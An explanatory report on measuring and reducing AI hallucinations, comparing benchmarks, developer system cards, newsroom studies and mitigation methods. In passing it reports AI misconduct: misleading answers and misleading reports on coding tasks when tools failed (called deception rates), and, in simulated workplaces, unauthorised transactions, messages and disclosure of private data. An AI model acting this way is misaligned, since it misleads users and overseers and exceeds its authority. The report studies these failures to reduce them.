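On v1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68.4% and a hallucination rate of 70.0%, compared with 48.3% and 4.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. Their net scores are almost the same, but Fable 5.1 gives about ten times as many wrong answers.

Fable 5.1's wrong-answer share is 22.1% (31.6% × 0.700), and Argon's is 2.2% (51.7% × 0.043). The table applies different values of c, the penalty for each wrong answer, and includes Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the highest net score, 54. Carbon's figures are approximate because they come from its rounded net score and its hallucination rate of 11%.

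| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 68.4 | about 59 | 48.3 |
| Wrong | 22.1 | about 5 | 2.2 |
| Partly right or no answer | 9.5 | about 37 | 49.5 |
| Score with c = 0 | 68.4 | about 59 | 48.3 |
| Score with c = 1 | 46.3 | 54 | 46.1 |
| Score with c = 9 | −130.7 | about 18 | 28.3 |

The top-ranked model depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Fable 5.1 leads if there is no penalty, Carbon leads if each wrong answer cancels one right answer, and Argon leads if each cancels nine. Argon overtakes Carbon at a penalty of about 4.4. At a penalty of 1, the difference of 0.2 between the scores of Fable 5.1 and Argon is too small to be meaningful on a test of 3,000 questions, but the difference in how many answers they got wrong is far too large to be due to chance.

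A firm with c = 9 should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Of the questions each model answered either correctly or incorrectly, Argon got about 96% right, Carbon 93% and Fable 5.1 76%. For questions like these, the firm could release an assistant based on either Gemini model, but releasing one that answered as readily as Fable 5.1 would be worse than releasing nothing. A firm with c = 1 could release an assistant based on any of the three.

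Argon is cautious and leaves about half the questions without a full answer, which could drive users away. Suppose the firm loses d points for each of those questions and gains one point for each right answer. With c = 9, Fable 5.1 would become the better choice only if d were more than about 4. That seems unlikely for an assistant whose users can turn to ordinary search results. It is more plausible for a voice assistant competing with a rival that answers more often, since people may stop using a speaker that keeps saying it doesn't know.

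A firm cannot decide whether to release an assistant from these scores alone. AA-Omniscience uses hard questions and does not let models search, so a finished assistant should do better on most of what people ask it. A developer can also change how readily a model answers, as the experiment with GPT-5-mini's instructions showed, and Fable 5.1 might guess less if its instructions set a heavy penalty for errors. Still, the example shows that a firm needs to know the share of wrong answers as well as the net score.

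### OpenAI's tests of its own models

Unlike outside researchers, OpenAI has a record of what people ask ChatGPT. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical document published with the model, used prompts chosen to represent real ChatGPT conversations. The models answered with web search switched on. Another model, which could also search the web, then listed the factual claims in each response and checked them for errors.

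| Model | Responses with at least one major factual error |
|---|---|
| o3 | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 20.6% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 11.6% |

On OpenAI's test, the share of responses with a major error was 78% lower for the reasoning version of GPT-5 than for o3, and 44% lower for the faster version than for GPT-4o. GPT-5 did much worse on AA-Omniscience three months later. Artificial Analysis put Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate at 28%, and GPT-5's rate at a high reasoning setting was more than three times that, or above 80%, compared with 4.8% on OpenAI's test.

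The two results are compatible. AA-Omniscience used difficult specialist questions without search, while OpenAI's test used ordinary prompts with a search tool. The denominator of AA-Omniscience's rate also excludes every question the model got right, whereas OpenAI's percentage is a share of all responses, including many that were easy to get right.

OpenAI's study uses the more realistic questions, but the company chose the prompts, ran the test and published the result itself. Its grading model agreed with human reviewers on only about three quarters of claims. The prompts also date from 2025, and people may now give ChatGPT harder tasks.

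OpenAI published more recent figures, from an internal hallucination test, when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) found from archived copies of the announcement that the figures changed twice in about a day. The announcement first listed rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then 2% and 9.4%, then the original numbers again. OpenAI told Forlini that most test results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and how the test is run.

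The 2.2-point drop halved Astra's reported hallucination rate, though the same change would hardly matter to a score of 60%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate the margin of error. For a rate of 4.2%, it would be almost three points either way with 200 questions and a little over one point with 1,000.

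Astra is well ahead of Sol in both pairs of numbers, as it is on AA-Omniscience. Because the results agree, Astra probably does hallucinate less, though neither test shows how often its users receive a false answer.

### What journalists found in live products

Two studies tested finished assistants, including their search tools and the instructions their makers had given them. Both covered subjects that journalists know well enough to check the answers.

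The larger study was *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, a search assistant. Journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact.

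The reviewers found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. The most common was poor sourcing, such as a missing or misleading link, which affected 31% of answers. Major problems with accuracy, including invented details and outdated facts, affected 20%, and some answers had both kinds of problem. The 45% is therefore not a hallucination rate, though Voronoi, a site for data graphics, and many news reports described it as the share of cases in which assistants misrepresented news content.

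Outdated facts were a particular weakness. Several assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. A model that answers from old training data can make this mistake, even though a web search would correct it. AA-Omniscience would not reveal the problem, because its questions have stable answers and models are not allowed to search.

Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. A model's test scores are therefore not enough to judge the product built on it. Google's models did well on several factual tests in 2025, but the Gemini assistant was the least helpful of the four for finding out where an answer came from.

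In a smaller BBC study a few months earlier, 51% of answers had significant problems, compared with 37% in the BBC's part of the later study. The products had improved, though the comparison is rough because the questions and reviewers were not identical in the two rounds.

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), a study from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, set a narrower task. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar copied a passage from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. They gave the passages to eight search assistants and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address of the source. They chose passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in the first three results, so a capable search assistant should have been able to find the source.

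The assistants gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries, ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers, and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok answered more questions correctly than the free ones but also gave more wrong answers, because they declined less often. Claude Fable 5.1 shows the same pattern on AA-Omniscience, with more knowledge but also more guessing.

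The 60% figure does not apply to ordinary questions, because few people paste a paragraph into an assistant to find out where it came from. Some publishers had also blocked the assistants' software from reading their pages. In those cases, the right reply was that the assistant could not find the article, so the study is better evidence of whether assistants say when they cannot find an answer than of their general accuracy. Both studies predate the models of 2026, so their percentages may not describe current models.

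### Where the two kinds of evidence agree

Newer systems give fewer false answers in both benchmarks and live tests. The improvement appears in AA-Omniscience, in OpenAI's sample of ChatGPT prompts and in the BBC's repeated questions, and different people chose the questions and judged the answers in each. A developer could train a model to do well on one public test, but that would not explain all three results.

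Tests also showed that assistants in 2025 tended to answer rather than abstain. In the EBU and BBC study, the assistants declined to answer only about 0.5% of questions. On AA-Omniscience that November, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, although there was no penalty for abstaining. Gemini 4 Argon's results are evidence that at least one leading model now abstains more on a benchmark, but nobody has yet shown that Google's consumer products abstain to the same degree.

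Citations are also a weakness. The assistants the Tow Center tested invented or confused sources, the models tested on HalluHard cited documents that did not contain the claim, and Oumi found that many correct AI Overviews were inadequately supported by their sources. A lower share of wrong answers on a recall test does not show that citations have improved, because the model cites nothing in such a test.

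In 2025, published error rates for leading systems ranged from under 5% in OpenAI's study to more than 60% in the Tow Center's. The studies asked different questions and counted errors differently, which accounts for almost all of that range.

### Why ordinary users meet a different rate

The rate that users meet is an average over everything they ask, weighted by how often they ask it. Suppose that 70% of questions are easy and an assistant gets 1% of them wrong, 25% are moderately hard with 5% wrong, and 5% are very hard with 40% wrong. The overall error rate is

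(0.70 × 1%) + (0.25 × 5%) + (0.05 × 40%) = 3.95%

If people come to trust the assistant and the share of very hard questions grows to 15%, replacing easy ones, the overall hallucination rate rises to 7.85% even though the model has not changed. For the same reason, a better model might not reduce the errors people encounter if it encouraged them to ask harder questions.

Most benchmark questions are hard, because a question that every model answers correctly cannot show which model is better. Artificial Analysis removed questions that every model got right when it made v1.1. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes an exception, Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures the share of easy questions that a model answers correctly on every attempt. In December 2026, a rival's model had the best score, 92.4%.

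Getting a question right every time is a strict standard. A model with a 99.9% chance of answering a question correctly has only about a 90% chance of doing so 100 times in a row. A score of 92.4% is therefore consistent with very few errors in any single conversation. A test that asks each question only once would probably miss such rare errors.

Live tests use real products, but the testers still choose the questions. Journalists asked about news, where facts change quickly, but many requests to an assistant, such as rewriting an email or setting a timer, may involve no factual claims. Including those requests lowers the measured hallucination rate.

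Products also change faster than researchers can study them. The answers in the EBU and BBC study were about four months old when it was published, and Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. An assistant may also use a cheaper model for simple questions, search the web only some of the time, or behave differently in another language. A score for the most capable model at its longest reasoning setting may apply to a system that few users of the free product reach.

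Firms could get closer to the true rate by checking a random sample of real conversations, as OpenAI tried to do, but checking becomes harder as errors become rarer. Suppose 2% of answers are false, and a grading model catches 90% of those but also wrongly marks 3% of correct answers as false. The measured rate would be about 4.7%, and more than half of the flagged answers would be correct. To tell a 2% rate from a 1% rate, a firm would need experts to check the flagged answers and a sample of the rest, which takes far more time than running a benchmark.

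## Methods that reduce false answers

A developer can give a model better material before it answers, train it to abstain, check its answer before the user sees it, or change the product so that errors do less harm. Leading firms combine these methods and rarely report how much each one contributes. All of them have drawbacks, usually added time or fewer useful answers.

### Retrieval

Retrieval adds text to the prompt, the material that the model processes before it writes. A typical system follows these steps:

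1. The model, or other software, turns the question into search queries.
2. A search engine returns pages, and software splits them into passages.
3. The software keeps the few passages that best match the question.
4. It puts them in the prompt, with an instruction to answer from them and cite them.
5. The model writes the answer.

The model still predicts one word at a time, but the passages change its predictions. If a passage gives a person's date of birth, most of the probability that was spread over many dates moves to that date.

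OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests of the same models with and without web access. The models wrote long answers about broad concepts, specific people or places, and the lives of notable individuals. The model o3 then listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them online in groups of ten. The table combines two of OpenAI's charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

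| Share of claims with errors | GPT-5 with reasoning, no web | GPT-5 with reasoning, web | o3, no web | o3, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Specific people or places | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Web access removed about three quarters of the errors in biographies, but only a quarter to a third of those in o3's answers about concepts and people or places. Biographies contain many dates and job titles that rarely appear in training text, so searching helps more. GPT-5 without web access made fewer errors than o3 with it, so using the better model mattered more than adding search.

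Web search helps less on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a commentary citing Mashable, gives a hallucination rate of 10.9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 without the web. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports major errors in 5.8% of its responses, apparently with web access. If both figures use the same measure, searching roughly halved the rate. Of the two earlier models, GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 without the web (12.7% against 16.8%) but worse with it (8.8% against 7.3%), so using search results well seems to be partly a separate skill from recalling facts.

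Citations are especially unreliable when a model has no search tool. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* quotes a *Nature* article in which the researcher Asai describes a test of literature reviews. Without internet access, GPT-5 invented or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o, but it still got 39% of its citations wrong.

Searching takes time and money, and the extra text makes each answer more expensive to generate. This text can also make a model less likely to abstain. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2025), a study by Google and university researchers, separated retrieved text that contained enough information to answer a question from text that did not. Google's small model Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no retrieved text, but to 66.1% when the text was insufficient. Relevant-looking passages apparently led it to answer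 when it would otherwise have abstained. A firm can reduce this risk by using software to check whether the passages are sufficient before the model answers.

A cited page may also fail to support the answer, as Oumi found with many AI Overviews. Suppose a museum's website mentions plans for a new wing in 2027. An assistant might answer that the wing opens in 2027, add an architect's name from its training data, and cite the website for both. The link works and leads to the right museum's page, but 2027 is only the planned date there, and the page does not mention the architect. A checker has to compare each claim with the cited passage to find such errors.

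### Training a model to abstain

In reinforcement learning, the developer has a model answer the same question several times and scores each attempt. In a common version, training then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. To encourage the model to abstain, the developer keeps the usual 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, but subtracts points for a wrong answer.

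The table shows how this works for two invented questions with ten attempts each. On the hard question, two attempts are right, six are wrong and two are abstentions. On the easy question, seven are right, one is wrong and two are abstentions. The last three columns give each attempt's score minus the group's average.

| Question and penalty for a wrong answer | Average score | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
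|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, no penalty | 0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Hard, penalty of 1 | −0.4 | +1.4 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Easy, no penalty | 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Easy, penalty of 1 | 0.6 | +0.4 | −1.6 | −0.6 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, training discourages abstaining as strongly as it discourages answering wrongly. With a penalty of 1, training encourages abstaining on the hard question but still discourages it on the easy one. Over many questions, the model can learn to abstain when its chance of being right is low. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in each question's instructions, so that the same model can guess more readily in a quiz and abstain more readily on questions about medicines.

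OpenAI applied a related idea to tasks that GPT-5 could not complete. It disabled the model's search tool, made the tool return errors, or removed the image that a question was about, then rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. OpenAI compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3 on similar tests.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading answer when the browsing tool was broken | 61% | 11% |
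| Misleading answer when the image was missing | 87% | 9% |
| Misleading report on a coding task | 47% | 17% |
| Abstained when a question had no proper answer | 44% | 53% |

OpenAI calls the first three results deception rates, but describing an image that nobody supplied is also a hallucination. The last row is less encouraging, since GPT-5 failed to abstain on nearly half of the questions where it should have. On SimpleQA, without web access, it answered 55% of questions correctly and 40% wrongly, so it abstained on about 5%. Training GPT-5 to report a broken tool evidently did not make it abstain whenever it lacked a fact.

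This training can also fail when it conflicts with other instructions. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results for questions about missing images when the prompt required a strict format, such as a single whole number. GPT-5.1 gave an unsupported answer 34.3% of the time, and its successor, GPT-5.2, did so 88.8% of the time. With looser format rules, GPT-5.2's rate was 54%. OpenAI explained that GPT-5.2 had prioritized following the format over abstaining. Developers often require strict formats so that other software can read a model's output. They can partly avoid this problem by allowing "unknown" as an answer.

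The main drawback of abstention is the loss of right answers. The Executive Brief's *Google paper tackles LLM hallucinations with “faithful uncertainty”* describes research from Google in which cutting an error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Out of 100 questions, such a model would go from 75 right answers to 36. If the 5% target applies to the answers it still gives, its wrong answers would fall from 25 to about 2, and it would abstain on the other 62 questions. The firm would then lose 39 right answers to prevent 23 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a right one does good.

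Better calibration lets a model avoid errors by abstaining while losing fewer right answers. If its confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, the model could abstain on all 25 questions it would get wrong and still answer the other 75 correctly.

### What OpenAI and Google have said about their 2026 models

OpenAI has published several comparisons for its 2026 models, most of which give relative changes rather than error rates. *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* (Peters) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance. It also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations where users had reported an error. A 52.5% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of claims to 9.5%, or from 2% to just under 1%.

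OpenAI again tested its next two main models on conversations in which users had reported errors. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) found slightly fewer factual errors in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5, and significantly fewer repetitions of the reported error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) found substantially fewer errors in Astra than in Sol, especially at settings that allow little reasoning. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

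The choice of conversations may also exaggerate progress. If many of them were included because an older model got them wrong, a new model with different weaknesses would do better on them even if it made just as many errors elsewhere. This is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because Astra also had a lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, whose questions did not come from complaints.

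OpenAI explains the drop only in general terms, saying that its work on aligning Astra with the company's rules ranged from choosing pretraining data to grading answers in reinforcement learning. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra, which is consistent with the training on broken tools. OpenAI does not separate the effect of this training from the effects of greater knowledge or longer reasoning.

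Google has disclosed less. By the spring of 2026, it had published accuracy scores for its models but no hallucination rates for the latest ones. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented that model as suited to coding, office work and defence against cyberattacks. *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), from the automated news-checking site The Stochastic Parrot, used a small test of 20 prompts to examine Google's wording about hedging, but did not rank Argon against other models.

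The cause of Argon's 4% hallucination rate is uncertain. The model leaves about half of the questions on AA-Omniscience without a full answer. Google may have penalised wrong answers in training, but cautious instructions or separate software that blocks doubtful answers could produce the same pattern.

### Why longer reasoning can help or hurt

A reasoning model writes intermediate text before its answer, so it can draft a reply, check it for errors such as conflicting dates, and revise it. This helps most when the prompt contains everything the model needs, as in counting the letters of a word. More reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned, but it may help the model choose a good search query or recognise that it should abstain.

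In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 gave wrong answers to 33% of the questions on PersonQA, a test of facts about people, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*. That was about twice the rate of the earlier o1. OpenAI said that o3 made more claims overall, and so more right ones and more wrong ones, but that it needed more research to explain the result. BGR's *ChatGPT o3 Hallucinates More Than o1, And OpenAI Has No Idea Why* stressed that OpenAI had no training method that stopped the model from making things up.

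Part of the explanation appears to be that o3 attempted more questions. On the same test, o1 left 37% of questions unanswered and o3 left only 8%. OpenAI reported accuracy of 47% for o1 and 59% for o3, so out of every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If training rewards only correct final answers, it encourages a model to give a definite answer even when its reasoning is uncertain.

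Longer answers contain more claims, so errors accumulate as they do over the steps of a Siri request. A long chain of reasoning can go wrong similarly, because the model may treat an early guess as fact.

Reasoning does not always raise the error rate. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 in the tests of long answers. But on the questions about people and places, without the web, GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, had an error rate of 1.1%, compared with 1.4% for GPT-5 and 7.9% for o3. The differences probably depend more on what developers rewarded than on reasoning.

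### Checking an answer claim by claim

A system can also draft an answer and check it before the user sees it. One method, chain-of-verification, has four steps:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It turns the claims in the draft into separate questions. "She won the prize in 1998" becomes "When did she win the prize?"
3. It answers each question without the draft in the prompt, so that it cannot simply copy the original error.
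4. It compares the answers with the draft and rewrites the parts that disagree.

Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested the method on biographies written by Meta's Llama 65B. The share of facts that Wikipedia supported rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. These averages imply that unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. The model was weak by 2026 standards, but the result shows that checking can remove many errors with little loss of correct information.

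A model that checks itself can repeat its own mistake. If it learned the wrong year for a prize, it may give that year in the draft and again in the check. Checking against retrieved pages avoids this problem when the pages are reliable. OpenAI used such a procedure to grade GPT-5, and a similar system could run inside a product. An answer with 20 claims might then require five model calls instead of one: one to write the draft, one to list the claims, two to check them in groups of ten and one to revise the draft. The searches would take additional time. A research tool can take this long, but people expect a smart speaker to answer almost at once.

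The checker will also reject some true claims. However, OpenAI found that when its grading model disagreed with human reviewers, the model had often correctly spotted an error. Checking claims also does not catch omissions, such as those in Google's health Overviews.

### Detecting doubtful answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. The system generates perhaps ten answers, and another model groups those that mean the same thing. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group, although the words differ. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

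H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is 0 if all ten answers agree, about 0.33 if nine agree and one differs, and about 2.3 if all ten differ. The system can abstain or add a warning when H exceeds a chosen limit.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that treated differently worded answers as different even when they meant the same thing.

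The method takes a lot of computation because it needs several answers to each question. It also misses any error the model makes consistently. If the model has learned a false date and gives it ten times out of ten, the entropy is 0. The method can also raise false alarms when a question has many right answers, such as a request to name a French city.

A probe takes less computation to run. As a model generates each word, it computes long lists of numbers called internal states. To build a probe, researchers record these numbers for many answers, label which answers are false, and train a simple classifier to tell false answers from true ones. Running the classifier adds very little computation because the model already produces the numbers.

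In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model's internal states to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model wrote. They used web searches to label their examples. On long answers from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the probe scored 0.90 and semantic entropy scored 0.71. Pandey and colleagues' test of visible features scored only 0.55. The internal states seem to contain signs of uncertainty that are missing from the finished text.

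The share of errors a detector misses depends on how sensitive the firm makes it, so an AUROC does not give a single rate of missed errors. The next table converts the AUROCs into such rates. The conversion assumes that the detector's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width, so the figures are only a guide.

| AUROC | Errors missed if 20% of right answers trigger an alarm | Errors missed if 5% do |
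|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 81% |
| 0.79 | 38% | 69% |
| 0.90 | 17% | 43% |

When errors are rare, most alarms from even the best of these detectors would be false, as they are with a model that grades answers. If 20 of every 1,000 answers were false, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90, set to flag 5% of right answers, would catch about 11 of the false ones and also flag 49 right ones. It makes more sense for an alarm to trigger a web search or a second check than to block the answer, because a false alarm then causes only a short delay.

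Probes require access to a model's internal states, which a firm usually lacks if it rents the model from another company. Developers may also have to train a new probe for each model. A probe trained on invented names may miss an answer that falsely links two real people.

### Hedges, warnings and sources

An assistant that is unsure can hedge instead of declining to answer. The research described by The Executive Brief defines a hallucination as a confident error, so a suitably qualified wrong answer would not count as one. Hedging also keeps the correct answers that would be lost if the assistant declined. But a vague caution on every answer would not help, because the wording has to match how likely the model is to be right, and users have to respond to it.

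In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's unclear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

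Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated how accurate a model's answers were, and that longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Matching the wording to the model's own confidence brought people's estimates closer to its actual accuracy. A hedge at the start of a long, detailed answer may therefore have less effect than the same hedge in a short one.

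General warnings seem to be less useful. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people logic questions and estimation tasks, first without AI advice and then with it. They tested three ways of discouraging blind trust, including a disclaimer. These reduced acceptance of wrong advice but generally did not make people better at deciding when to follow the AI's advice. A warning that lowers trust in every answer also leads people to reject correct ones.

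Most warnings are not specific to the answer on the screen. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that ChatGPT may oversimplify complex issues and may make up a reply when someone asks whether it wrote an essay. The advice is useful, but people have to leave the conversation to find it.

Showing sources can help more than a general warning. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made participants more likely to rely on an answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the answers came with sources, participants relied less on the wrong ones. But the participants knew they were in a study and had questions to answer, so they may have been more careful than usual. People using Google, for example, rarely click the links in its AI summaries.

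### Restricting topics, actions and access

Restricting the topics an assistant can discuss blocks correct answers as well as false ones, so it makes the most sense for topics where an error would do great harm, even if errors there are rare. According to OpenAI, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2, with web access, had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five fields, including law and finance.

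Asking the user for confirmation suits actions such as purchases and messages. The developer gives the model a list of actions that need approval. Before taking one of these actions, the model prepares it, describes it to the user and waits for approval. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces, with ambiguous instructions designed to cause mistakes.

| Share of tasks with an unintended result | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
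|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Disclosure of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy prevented about four fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions. It helped Astra less because Astra made fewer mistakes without it. The policy did not reduce Astra's disclosures of private data, perhaps because the model did not treat those steps as needing approval. Easier tests can miss such failures. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that Sol scored 0.98 out of 1 for asking before a financial transaction, but in the harder test two months later it made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of cases.

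Asking users to confirm an action prevents an error only if they can spot it. They may notice that a taxi is going to the wrong address but not know that a payment is for the wrong amount. People who get frequent requests also start to approve them without reading, so firms have a reason to save them for actions that are costly or hard to undo.

In a staged release, the size of each stage limits what the firm can learn from it. If checkers examine n answers and find no dangerous ones, the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below about 3/n. After 60,000 clean answers, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 20,000. To show that it is below one in a million, checkers would need about 3 million clean answers.

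OpenAI can get some of this evidence before release by having the new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, taken from users who allow this, and using another model to look for faults. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this method predicted a 10% fall in cases where the model hid its uncertainty. When OpenAI tested the method on an existing model, its estimates for this group of faults were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The method exposes no users to new errors, but the grading model can miss some, and OpenAI considers its grader for fabricated facts less precise than the others. The method also cannot show how users would react to a false answer, because it replaces only one reply.

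### Which method suits which error

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, separates factual hallucinations from input hallucinations. The distinction is useful because an assistant that lacks a fact needs a different remedy from one that lacks a file. The table extends this distinction to the other errors.

| Error | Most suitable methods | Remaining weakness |
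|---|---|---|
| Invents a rare fact | Retrieval, then abstention if the search finds nothing | Related but insufficient passages can prompt a guess |
| Gives an outdated fact | Retrieval | The page may be out of date too |
| Repeats a common false belief | Checking against independent sources | Repeated sampling may show no disagreement |
| Misreports a supplied text | Checking each claim against that text | Omissions |
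| Describes a missing file or a failed search | Training on broken tools, and software that reports the failure | Strict output formats |
| Cites a page that does not support the claim | Checking the claim against the cited passage | The checker may misjudge paraphrases |
| Takes the wrong action | Confirmation, and an option to undo | Users may approve without reading |

Combining methods helps most when they fail on different questions. If retrieval prevents half of all errors and a later check catches half of the rest, a quarter remain. But if both rely on the same false web page, the check may catch nothing. A firm gains more from checking answers against a source the model did not use than from running the same check twice.

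The product also limits which methods are useful. Retrieval would help little on a phone that summarises news alerts, because the prompt already contains the text it needs. Checking the summary against each alert would be more useful, and the phone could show the original alerts whenever the check failed. A smart speaker has no screen for sources and little time for checking, so it depends more on the model's ability to abstain. For a command such as turning on a lamp, ordinary software can check the device the model chose against a list of devices in the home and reject it if it is not listed.
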